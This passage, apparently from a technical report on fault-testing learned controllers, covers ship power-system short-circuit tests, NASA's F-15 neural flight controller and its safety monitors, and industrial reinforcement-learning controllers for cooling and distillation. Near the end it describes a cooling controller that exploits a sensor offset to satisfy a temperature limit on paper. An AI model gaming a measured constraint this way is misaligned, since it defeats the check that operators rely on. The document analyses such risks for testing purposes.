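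There is also little evidence on damage. Classification rules require generators to withstand at least three times their full-load current for two seconds in a short circuit. A test that lasts a quarter of a second is well within that time, but the current in the first few cycles can be much higher, and each repeat stresses the generator again. A ship that repeats the test every five years would undergo about five tests in its first 20 years, including the initial one. The Indian Register asks owners to spread the tests across the generators so that no single machine bears all the stress. MTS recommends designing new ships for testing.

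Low-voltage power systems are harder to test because their fault currents are so high. OneStep Power says a live short circuit is generally not an option on these systems because it is likely to cause serious damage. The company has an interest in saying so, but others accept much of this. OneStep Power's *GVRT Testing or Short circuit?* quotes MTS guidance that live methods don't suit every type of DP power plant, and the Indian Register allows alternatives on low-voltage ships. According to MTS's *Technical and Operational Guidance Notes*, a draft on low-voltage systems is open for comment until January 2027.

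OneStep Power's own method creates the voltage disturbance without a short circuit. One device briefly diverts the regulator's output from the generator to a dummy load. The generator's voltage falls and the regulator raises its output to compensate, so when the device reconnects the regulator to the generator, the voltage recovers and overshoots. A second device opens and recloses breakers to produce a sharper dip. Neither device requires a change to the protection settings.

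According to the company, the method found new voltage regulators on several ships that seemed stable in normal operation but became unstable after a disturbance, including one that had passed an ordinary test with sudden load changes. OneStep Power's *Repeatable and Safe Voltage Dip Ride Through Testing for Dynamically Positioned Vessels* (2020) also reports instabilities in tests of four anonymised ships.

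However, no fault current flows in such a test, so it can't show whether a generator can supply that current, whether the current sensors and relays detect it, or whether a breaker can interrupt it. OneStep Power covers some of this with separate tests, for example by feeding current through the sensors. The company considers the combined tests at least as good as a live short circuit. Whether that is true depends on how many defects appear only when all these parts have to respond at once, and nobody seems to have measured this by running both kinds of test on the same ships.

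A third option is to feed simulated fault currents and voltages into the ship's real protection relays, as in the bench tests described earlier. DNV's Steven Cargill presents this as a low-stress supplement that reduces the risk of having to repeat a live test. All these parties have commercial interests, since OneStep Power sells test devices and testing, Aspin Kemp sells power plants, and DNV sells the modelling that accompanies live tests.

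This is less settled than DNV's phrase suggests. In December 2025, IMCA's committee considered a member's technical input on testing requirements for one of its guidance documents. Members found the input valuable, but one recorded concern was the "risk of enabling shipyards to avoid necessary testing". The committee postponed revising the document.

### The present rules

The Indian Register's guidelines of December 2025 handle the disagreement by giving ships different labels. A ship that operates with closed bus-ties can receive one of three notations:

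| Notation | Computer simulation of the power system | Simulated faults through a built-in test system | Live short circuits and earth faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLB | Required | Not required | Not required |
| CLB-S | Required | Required | Not required |
| CLB-T | Required | Required | Required |

All three also require an enhanced FMEA and tests of failures such as wrong fuelling and excitation. For class 3 ships, open bus-ties remain the default, and the owner must show that closed bus-ties are equally safe. An oil company hiring a ship can tell from the final letter of the notation whether the ship's switchboard has ever been tested with a real short circuit.

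Each notation requires its tests to be repeated at least every five years with a surveyor present, though the repeat tests may be narrower in scope than the initial ones. Major changes that could affect how the power system rides through a fault also require new tests.

DNV has revised its recommended practice, RP-0591, along similar lines. *Promoting more robust DP power systems with closed bus-ties* introduces three qualifiers, CB, CBS and CBT, with additional technical and testing requirements. It also promotes built-in test systems, models and simulators, which could reduce the burden of frequent testing. DNV says few class 3 ships have closed bus-ties so far, so experience with the most demanding cases is limited.

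The rules still lag behind new designs. DNV's *Clarifications on blackout recovery requirements for DP notation closed bus-ties qualifiers* concerns shuttle tankers whose main engine drives a propeller directly as part of the DP system. The qualifiers require these ships to recover from a blackout, but the existing text didn't say how to arrange recovery with this type of engine.

Other bodies have moved towards common methods. The American Bureau of Shipping added the MTS guidelines on riding through faults to its own guide in 2021 (ABS, 2024). IMCA, MTS and the oil companies' forum OCIMF have since published a joint approach to proving that a DP ship tolerates single faults (OCIMF, *Maritime Organisations Publish Landmark Guidance on Dynamic Positioning Safety and Assurance*). For owners of older ships, part of the cost is equipment. ABB, which supplies such upgrades, lists arc protection,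 better generator protection and monitoring for hidden failures among the main requirements in *Quality upgrades can meet stricter closed bus rules*.

### A certified ship that blacked out

The most useful evidence on the limits of these tests comes from an accident. IMCA's *Case Study*, published in January 2023, describes a construction ship that its classification society had certified and tested for operation with closed bus-ties. The crew regularly tested blackout recovery, and all six thrusters usually came back within 25 to 30 seconds.

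The failure began with an open circuit breaker that still conducted on one of its three phases. The protection system detected an abnormal voltage on the disconnected generator and blocked it from reconnecting. But the generator kept running at full voltage, and the control system classified it as healthy. The faulty breaker overloaded two transformers that measure voltage, which failed one after the other. The second failure sent voltage surges through the whole switchboard.

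The surges damaged measuring circuits in every section, and the resulting trips shut down all generators and thrusters. They also disabled manual control of the switchboards and the automatic recovery that had worked well in the tests. The ship drifted off station until the crew reset the breakers of the measuring circuits.

IMCA concludes that the design had unidentified failure modes. Shutting down the faulty generator would have removed this danger, and IMCA also advises opening the bus-ties until the crew understands a fault. The U.S. Coast Guard similarly advises isolating a generator after a critical alarm until someone has found the cause. Crews can take either precaution without anyone having predicted the exact fault.

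Part of the difficulty is that this fault was partial and developed over time, unlike a bolted short circuit, which is sudden and complete. MTS notes that intermittent faults have contributed to several well-known DP incidents, but that testers have historically examined them less closely than permanent ones.

Open bus-ties limit the damage from some such events, though they would not have prevented every one. In IMCA's *Open bus saved the day*, a real short circuit in a thruster drive blacked out one switchboard, but the ship was operating with its bus-ties open and kept its position. IMCA asks whether the operator could have been confident that a closed bus-tie would have opened in time.

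### Nuclear start-up tests

Nuclear plants go through comparable tests before they enter regular service. Regulatory Guide 1.68, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on initial test programmes, calls for operators to raise the power in steps and test the plant's response at each level. At full power they trip the turbine, which cuts off the main outlet for the reactor's steam. They also disconnect the plant from outside power, so the emergency diesel generators have to start and supply the essential pumps.

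The operators run the loss-of-power test at low reactor power so that the fuel produces less residual heat if something goes wrong. The reactor's protection system remains active in both tests, so a wrong response by the ordinary controls should end in a shutdown.

Tests of the emergency diesels have exposed serious design errors. At the Shoreham plant in New York State, a crankshaft broke during a load test in 1983, before the reactor had started. Inspectors found cracks in the crankshafts of the other two diesels. The designers had underestimated the stress from twisting vibrations, so all three redundant machines shared a weakness that an analysis assuming independent failures would have missed.

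American regulators also accept a compromise like the one on ships. An owner who wants to raise a plant's licensed power can argue that analysis and operating experience make it unnecessary to repeat the largest tests.

### Staged faults on power grids

Grid engineers stage a fault by connecting a live line to the ground, often through a thin wire that burns away. They choose a time when the grid can run without the line, and they keep backup protection ready in case the first breaker fails.

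Some staged tests on distribution lines imitated a fallen power line. Standard calculations often assume a solid connection to the ground, which gives a large current. In the tests, the measured current ranged from almost nothing on dry asphalt to around 75 amps on reinforced concrete. Many lines carry more than that in normal use, so a relay that trips only on high current can leave a live wire in the street.

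Engineers can also trip a healthy generator and watch how the rest of the grid responds. *A New Thermal Governor Modeling Approach in the WECC* (Pereira, Undrill and colleagues, 2003) reports such tests on the western North American grid. The frequency recovered less than the models predicted. The models assumed that power stations would raise their output and sustain it, but at many stations a higher-level controller returned the output to its scheduled value. A simulation of the basic speed governors alone could not have shown this. A learned controller added above existing loops could cancel their response in the same way.

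### Power cuts in data centres

In a data centre, testers open the breaker that connects the building to the public grid. Batteries power the servers while the diesel generators start, and the cooling then has to restart on generator power. The cooling restart is easy to underestimate because the servers keep producing heat on battery power, while large chillers can take minutes to return to full output.

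When a data centre is tested before the first customers move in, electric heaters usually take the place of the servers, so no data is lost if something goes wrong. At a working site, operators can limit the test to one part of the building or move the computing work elsewhere first, and technicians stand by to restore power.

The failures aren't always electrical. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's disaster exercises, describes an exercise in which a data centre had to run on generators for an extended period. The staff needed to buy a large amount of fuel but didn't know the procedure for approving emergency spending, a problem that no model of the power system would have included. One employee offered to put the bill on a personal credit card.

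### What changes with a learned controller

Much of this practice would work just as well on a system run by a learned controller. Testers can start with simulations, choose a low-risk fault for the live test, and check afterwards that every setting has been restored.

Live tests may be most valuable for validating a model of the plant. Engineers can connect the learned controller to the validated model, as on a bench, so a few on-site tests would support thousands of simulated ones. The physical measurements of pumps and valves would still hold after the controller is retrained, so the owner would have to repeat on site only the tests that involve the controller, such as the switch to the fallback controller.

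But the ship trials test only for failure modes on a known list. Specialists have been adding to that list for decades, and the construction ship still blacked out because of a fault that wasn't on it. A learned controller can also make errors of its own, and there is no agreed list of those.

When a learned controller uses a validated model, the validation also covers a smaller share of the conditions the model may have to predict. The crew of a DP ship chooses from a limited set of approved configurations, so the model has to be right only for those. A learned controller may find a combination of set points that no operator would have chosen and that is far from anything tested live. Testers can at least record which conditions the controller reaches in simulation and compare them with the conditions in the on-site tests. If the controller reaches conditions that the on-site tests didn't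 cover, testers can restrict the controller or plan the next live test there.

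## A neural flight controller tested with induced failures

In 2006, NASA pilots flew a modified F-15 fighter while a neural network adjusted its controls and test software deliberately made parts of the aircraft fail. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, tested an aircraft rather than a factory, but its published record is unusually detailed, covering the controller's design, the induced failures, the pilots' ratings and the network's weights as they changed in flight. The engineers expected the network to help pilots after a failure, but in some flights it made the aircraft harder to fly.

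### How the controller worked

The pilot moved a stick, but nothing mechanical connected it to the control surfaces. Computers positioned every surface, in four steps described by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*:

1. A reference model translated the stick position into the motion of an ideal aircraft, such as a nose that rises at a certain rate.
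2. The computer used a simplified aerodynamic model to work out which surface positions should produce that motion.
3. A feedback controller compared the actual motion with the ideal one and corrected the command.
4. A neural network added a second correction, which it learned from the remaining errors.

The first three steps form a complete model-based controller, so testers could switch the network off and compare results with and without it. The network received no information about what had failed, so it had to infer a suitable correction from the tracking errors, which are the differences between the actual and the ideal motion.

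Pitch (nose up or down), roll and yaw (nose left or right) each had a separate small network. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, list 7, 6 and 10 inputs for the three, which makes 23 weights in total. Each network multiplied its inputs by its weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, it changed each weight by

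−G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125 seconds.

The first product moves the weight for as long as an error occurs together with that input, and the second pulls the weight back towards zero. The constants G and L set the speed of learning and the strength of the pull.

The engineers restricted the learning by capping the size of each weight and giving each input a dead zone, a range of errors too small to cause any learning. To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw. The network would then start learning only after a failure.

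### Protecting the aircraft from the network

The network ran on a single processor without a backup, so one hardware or software error could have sent an extreme command to the control surfaces. The engineers therefore put the safety monitors in the aircraft's flight computers, which had four redundant channels. If a monitor triggered, the conventional flight controls took over.

The first monitor used fixed limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a simulation in which the network suddenly commanded the nose up as hard as it could. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the engineers considered the motion unacceptable, but the monitor never reacted because the sideways acceleration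 stayed below its limit. Abort limits in a plant can also be overshot. A reactor that is heating quickly may keep heating after the fallback controller takes over, so the limit has to leave room for the overshoot.

The engineers then added a floating limiter, a window of allowed values that slowly follows the network's command. Small, fast corrections fit within the window, and large, slow ones pass because the window has time to move with them. When a large, fast change in one direction reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows the command, stops the learning and, if the change lasts more than a fraction of a second, disengages the network. In the pitch simulation, this kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

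To check the loads on the airframe, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, injecting an extreme network command at a different half-second point in each run. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any predicted load exceeded 80% of the design limit, they didn't fly that manoeuvre unless further analysis cleared it. This is a thorough version of the test described in the first section, in which testers overwrite a controller's output to check the safeguards around it.

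In flight, the floating limiter disengaged the network a few times, all during very aggressive flying. The network never had a runaway failure in flight, so the evidence that the limiter would contain one comes from simulation.

### A frozen tail surface and reversed canards

The F-15 has a movable horizontal tail surface, called a stabilator, on each side. The two move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help it roll. In the first induced failure, software held the left stabilator at its trim position (the position for steady flight) or at −2 or −4 degrees from trim. Pulling the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force and also made the aircraft roll. In one test at −4 degrees, the right stabilator had to move by 3 degrees and the aileron on each wing by nearly 6 to keep the aircraft level.

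The surface stopped moving, so the air acted on it much as it would on a jammed surface. But its actuator was healthy, and the pilot could regain control of it by ending the test. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the team ruled out larger angles because a sudden return to the conventional controls would have jolted the aircraft too much. The handover to the fallback controller therefore limited how large a failure they could test.

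The second failure involved the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings. Software normally turns them according to the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and the F-15 needs this to stay stable in pitch. The testers multiplied the canards' response by a factor. A factor of 1 leaves the response normal, 0 stops it, and a negative factor turns the canards the wrong way. The most severe setting in the 2006 handling tests was −0.5. This failure affects both sides equally, whereas a frozen stabilator makes the aircraft lopsided.

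### What the pilots reported

After a flight with no failure, two NASA test pilots flew with each failure, first without the network and then with it. In one task, they flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The pilot deliberately left his position and returned to it ("gross acquisition" on the test cards), then tried to hold it precisely ("fine tracking").

The pilots rated each part on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. Ratings from 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the aircraft has deficiencies that the pilot has to work around. A 7 means the pilot can control the aircraft but can't do the task adequately with any tolerable effort.

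| Left stabilator | Pilot | Returning, network off | Returning, network on | Holding, network off | Holding, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Working | B | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim, first attempt | A | 6 | Not flown | 5 | Not flown |
| Frozen at trim, second attempt | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen at trim | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 laterally |
| Frozen at −2° | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
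| Frozen at −2° | B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 laterally |
| Frozen at −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen at −4° | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 laterally |

The network did improve the pitch response. In Pilot A's flight at −2 degrees, the aircraft reacted faster, and a pitch command caused about 30% less unwanted roll. He said the aircraft felt more like it did without a failure.

Pilot B, however, encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll in two of his three flights with the network. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. He gave a separate lateral rating only when the network was on, so the two 7s have no exact counterparts among the earlier ratings, but his comments and the flight recordings clearly show a problem.

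A second task, in which the pilot aimed at an F-18 in a 3 g turn, also gave mixed results. With the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3. With it frozen at −2 degrees, Pilot B's pitch rating for staying on the target worsened from 2.5 to 6. With the canard failure, the network improved both pilots' ratings for holding formation, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 2, so testing only that failure and task would have made the network look much better. All these comparisons come from two pilots at one speed and altitude, mostly with one rating per combination, so they provide very little statistical evidence.

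### One weight and one dead zone

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used a linear model of the aircraft and its controls, in which each response is proportional to the command. They put the weights recorded at the end of each formation flight into the model and held them constant. The two flights that Pilot B had rated 7 stood out because the roll response weakened sharply when the stick moved faster than roughly 0.7 cycles a second, which doesn't happen in a normal aircraft.

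In the flight at −2 degrees, the main cause of the abnormal roll response was a weight called WQ4, which fed the roll signal into the pitch command and had settled at 0.33. Setting WQ4 to zero made the model's roll response normal again, but a sideways stick movement then caused more unwanted pitching, which the weight had been reducing.

A weight in the roll network, WP1, could have cancelled the harmful effect. In flight it was −0.15. When the engineers set it to its limit of −0.5 in the model, the roll response recovered with no apparent drawback. In Pilot B's flight at −4 degrees, WQ4 was also fairly high, but WP1 offset its effect and he had no oscillation.

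WP1 did not change in the −2 degree flight because, once the pilot began tracking, every error on its input fell below the dead-zone threshold, even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll. The engineers had derived the threshold from a simulation of a healthy aircraft, and a threshold that suits a healthy aircraft can be wrong for a damaged one. Burken and colleagues add that another input to the roll network had a dead zone that let through almost every error. The oscillation could therefore change some weights but not others.

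The linear model explained the problem only afterwards, because it needs the network's weights as an input and nobody knew them in advance. The aircraft responded to small stick movements in nearly the same way at all three frozen positions when the network was off, but the weights ended up different each time it was on. Testers of any adapting controller therefore need to record its internal state throughout the test so they can rerun the exact version that caused a problem.

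The network's small size also helped, because an engineer can change its 23 weights one at a time and see what happens. Testers could replay a recorded version of a much larger policy in the same way, but might not be able to trace an oscillation to a particular weight.

### Pilots who learned the failure

Pilot A's ratings of the stabilator frozen at trim show how much practice can matter. He had little experience of the failure when he first flew it without the network, and he gave a rating of 6 for returning to position. An unrelated fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could switch the network on. When he repeated the failure on a later day, he gave a 3 without the network, and he also gave a 3 with it on.

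The project team was supposed to show that the network could improve handling by one level, for example from the 4–6 range to the 1–3 range. The network did so when compared with Pilot A's first attempt, but made no difference to the ratings when compared with his second.

The pilots had adapted without noticing. Recordings show that they moved the stick diagonally, which cancelled the roll that a pure pitch command would have caused. This may also have made learning harder for the network, because pitch and roll errors then tended to occur together. Bomben and colleagues used one standard method to predict pilot ratings from the aircraft's measured response with the stabilator frozen at trim. The predicted rating was 8.4, but the pilots' actual ratings without the network ranged from 3 to 6. Practice may explain part of this gap, though the method may also be inaccurate for a lopsided aircraft.

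The order of the tests favoured the network, since pilots had already practised each failure without it. That makes small improvements with the network less convincing and Pilot B's worse lateral ratings more convincing. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the larger failures, without getting used to the small ones first. Testers could also vary whether the network is on or off in the first run.

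The same problem would arise in a plant. An operator who has handled a stuck valve twice during a test week will probably recognise it sooner the third time. If the learned controller is active only in the third run, the operator's learning will look like an effect of the controller.

### An aircraft more stable than its model

The canard failure was milder than planned. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model had predicted. At a factor of −0.5 and without the network, Pilot A gave ratings of 2.5 and 3 in formation flight, compared with 2 and 2 for the healthy aircraft, so there was little for the network to improve.

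Here the plant-model mismatch was on the safe side. Had the aircraft been less stable than predicted, the same setting could have been dangerous, which is a good reason to increase an induced failure in small steps and measure the response after each one. The mismatch went the other way when the stabilator was frozen at trim, with pitch oscillations dying out more slowly in flight than in the simulator. The measured damping ratio was 0.43 in flight and 0.50 to 0.72 in three sets of simulator runs, although the flight data were noisier.

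The team changed the software to allow larger canard failures. Bosworth reports the resulting stability margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The table converts them into the share of strength the pitch control loop could lose before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard factor | Tolerable loss, network off | Tolerable loss, network on |
|---|---|---|
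| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

This is the strongest evidence in the network's favour. It comes from measurements of the aircraft's response, so it depends much less on a pilot's opinion of the handling. The benefit was largest when the failure was severe.

The weights never clearly settled, especially with the larger failures. At a factor of −1.5, they kept changing as the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. After the second run, the aircraft followed its reference model more closely. But the network had also strengthened the control loop, which left less protection against instability at high frequencies and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe.

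The network had no measure of this margin, only of tracking errors, so it would have reacted only once oscillations began. Until then, the tracking errors would have shown steady improvement. A plant controller that adapts could lose its margin in the same way, so testers should measure its stability again after a long period of operation.

### The redesigned network and later aircraft

Burken and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the choice of inputs. One input to the network included the feedback controller's output, which the computer calculated from the same errors that drove the learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. A larger weight strengthened the feedback. With a signal delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computers, the stronger feedback could cause oscillations,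 which produced more errors and made the weight grow even faster.

The redesign removed that input and replaced the separate dead zones with one smaller dead zone for each axis. It also slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, made old weights decay and gave the yaw network a direct measure of sideslip. In flights with the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 to 7 degrees a second, whereas the old network had not improved it. The average rating for holding formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one.

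Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive comparison would need more ratings. Averages also hide large differences between ratings, since Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's lateral 7 with the old network average to 5. Because the team made five changes together, the flights can't show how much of the improvement came from the dead zones.

Larson and colleagues then fed the stick, pedal and throttle movements from one of these flights into the simulator. The simulated aircraft behaved almost exactly like the real one, which is good evidence that the aircraft model is accurate under that failure. It doesn't show that the simulator could have predicted a pilot-induced oscillation, because the pilot's reactions came from the recording.

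NASA's next tests used an F/A-18 and much simpler learning rules. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, compares three versions, the simplest of which had essentially one adjustable parameter each for pitch and roll. Two pilots flew them with simulated failures, including a severe loss of damping. The baseline controller made the healthy aircraft behave like a damaged one by following a different reference model, so no control surface had to be disabled.

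The simplest version of the controller had problems in the simulator before it flew. When the pilot gave rapid commands, or the parameters couldn't represent the type of failure, the controller kept adapting until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The second version added terms to restrain the learning. Although the simulator exposed this problem, Hanson and colleagues argue that full-scale piloted flights can reveal others that simulators and small remotely piloted aircraft miss.

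The results seem to support them. According to NASA, a much simpler controller achieved improvements similar to those on the F-15 in ten research flights in 2011. The team also found several harmful interactions between pilot and controller, and identified fixes for them. Simplifying the controller evidently didn't remove the problem of the pilot and controller both learning to correct the same error.

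Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) have since tested reinforcement learning in flight on a civil aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller continually estimates a simple local model of the aircraft and uses reinforcement learning to choose its commands. The conference paper *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* gives loss of control after unforeseen failures as the motive, and calls validation through flight testing a key challenge. Testers would need to fly the same failure with the learning on and off to show that the learning itself helps.

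## What operating records of learned controllers show

NASA published enough about its F-15 flights for outsiders to trace an oscillation to a single weight. Companies that run plants with learned controllers have published much less, and mostly about energy savings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that real-world trials in power systems are rare and mainly involve low-risk tasks such as managing a building's energy use. Two of the more informative public accounts concern cooling, which is a similar case.

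### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller that was running the cooling in several Google data centres by August 2018. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Of the combinations that meet its safety constraints, the program picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks the choice again before carrying it out.

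Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but describe no tests of them. The right-hand column below shows one way a tester could exercise each.

| Safeguard | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The program discards actions in which it has little confidence | Feed it readings unlike any in its training data |
| Two separate layers check each action | Send a forbidden set point from the cloud |
| A monitor watches for violated constraints | Falsify a temperature so that it crosses a limit |
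| A violation switches the system to a neutral state | Check what state the equipment actually reaches |
| Transfers are gradual | Force one when the learned and conventional set points are far apart |
| The cloud and the plant stay in constant contact | Cut the network link |
| Conventional rules serve as a backup | Run on them during a hot afternoon |
| Operators can always override the AI | Have an operator take over in the middle of a change |

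The conventional control rules may deserve the most attention, because after a year or two of AI control, the plant may not have run on them through a recent summer and the operators may be out of practice with them.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was about 30% lower on average after nine months of autonomous control, compared with 12% lower at the start. The baseline is performance before AI control, so these figures would include any other improvements made in the same months. They do not report the number of rejected actions, automatic switch-offs or operator overrides. They say they kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, so the record provides little evidence of how it would behave outside that range.

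It isn't entirely clear whether this controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) doesn't count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source confirms it. The distinction hardly matters for fault testing, because the controller's behaviour comes from training data either way.

### Two buildings with alternating controllers

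A later paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports far more about what went wrong. It describes its algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The algorithm chose set points for chillers, cooling towers and pumps at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site it alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller for three months, so both ran in similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

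The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. It could guarantee the constraints on actions by never considering a forbidden one. The readings it could only predict. At each step it considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of actions, and ten neural networks predicted the results. For an upper limit, it kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

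If the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the average prediction was 44.2 °F, a combination would pass with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F but not with one of 1 °F.

This margin protects the plant when the networks' predictions differ, but not when they all make the same mistake. During development, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the proposed actions at all. The conventional controller had made much the same choices throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict well from the sensor readings alone. A plain measure of prediction error would have missed this flaw. The team found it by changing one set point at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

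Luo and colleagues show results for one trial, in which the learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of the violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

Sensors caused many problems. Some were stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly, some reported physically impossible values, and others used different units from the limits in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of the problems that arose during operation and could fill a short gap with a recent reading. The team noticed others only by watching closely, or because the plant had already switched the learned controller off.

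An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's commands. The plant returned to conventional control automatically if a constraint violation exceeded a set tolerance or if the learned controller produced no action. Either side could also switch the learned controller off by hand, and Trane then had to turn it back on manually.

Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. For the energy comparison, they discarded the two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other. This is sensible for measuring energy, but with one change a day it removes about 8% of the data, and those hours would best show whether the handover went smoothly.

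### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A longer record comes from a Japanese chemical plant formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand because conventional control couldn't handle sudden changes in the weather. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning controller to adjust them. The training took about 30 trials in a simulator, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

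Engineers then checked the controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred (Yokogawa, 2022, lists the steps). Testing on past problems is useful, but it shows only what the controller would have done first, not how the column would have reacted, because the later readings reflect what the operators did at the time. Before the controller moved the valves itself, operators entered its proposed settings by hand.

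The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 with "basically, no human intervention". The plant kept its existing interlocks, and the two companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year. The companies report in Yokogawa (2023) that outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and that "no problems were observed".

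Yokogawa's later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They were presumably told no, since the companies count the run as continuous. It would be useful to know what the column was doing during each call.

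It's also unclear which version of the controller ran when. The 2023 announcement describes the controller as robust because the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. According to the customer story, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the scheduled maintenance. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the old version would have worked but the companies had a better one ready. But if the version changed, the first 840 hours are evidence about a different controller from the one that ran afterwards.

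In the same story, a plant employee puts the controller's reliability at 100%. By the earlier 3/n rule, a clean record of 840 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every 12 days. For 8,000 hours, roughly a year excluding the shutdowns, the limit is one every 16 weeks. Both figures depend on what the companies would have counted as a problem.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller works within rule-based limits, alongside the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, and that operators can return to conventional control. These protections are good engineering, but they make it harder to tell how much the controller itself contributed to a year without problems.

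### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents trained with the same algorithm were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this process, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out of the liquid so the plant can reuse it. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a serious mistake could do far more harm here than in a shopping centre.

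Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered "a wide range of process disturbances" and the agents' behaviour near operating limits. Neither account lists the disturbances, which could have included stuck valves and drifting sensors, or only ordinary changes in the flow and composition of the gas. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, with its safety functions and interlocks still in place.

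The results all come from the companies, which report 10–15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower power use, and significantly less manual intervention by operators. Yokogawa called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Of these, the drop in manual intervention comes closest to being evidence about reliability, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how often operators intervened and why. They may step in less because the agents run the unit well, or because they have been told to leave the agents alone. The number of alarms and interlock trips before and after the change would be more informative.

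### Faults nobody planned

Testers need real fault frequencies to weight their results. A good operating record could supply these, but the public accounts don't. Luo and colleagues, for instance, name many kinds of sensor problem but don't say how many of each they saw.

Records also cover slow changes. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as minerals and dirt build up inside them, and recover at once when cleaned. The Trane trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they covered a range of weather but not a full year or much ageing. The Yokkaichi record covers seasonal changes better than the Trane trials do.

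Operation can also expose a controller to events that a tester might never think to inject. In one of the Trane buildings, a sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and the main sensor would still read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues reasonably present this as a success.

But if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setting would produce a reading of 47 °F in the main pipe, so a correct repair would act like a fault, putting the water 2 °F over the limit until the controller adjusted or someone stepped in. Luo and colleagues show a large jump in readings after a recalibration at one point, though they don't report that this scenario happened. Testers could easily add such repairs to their list.

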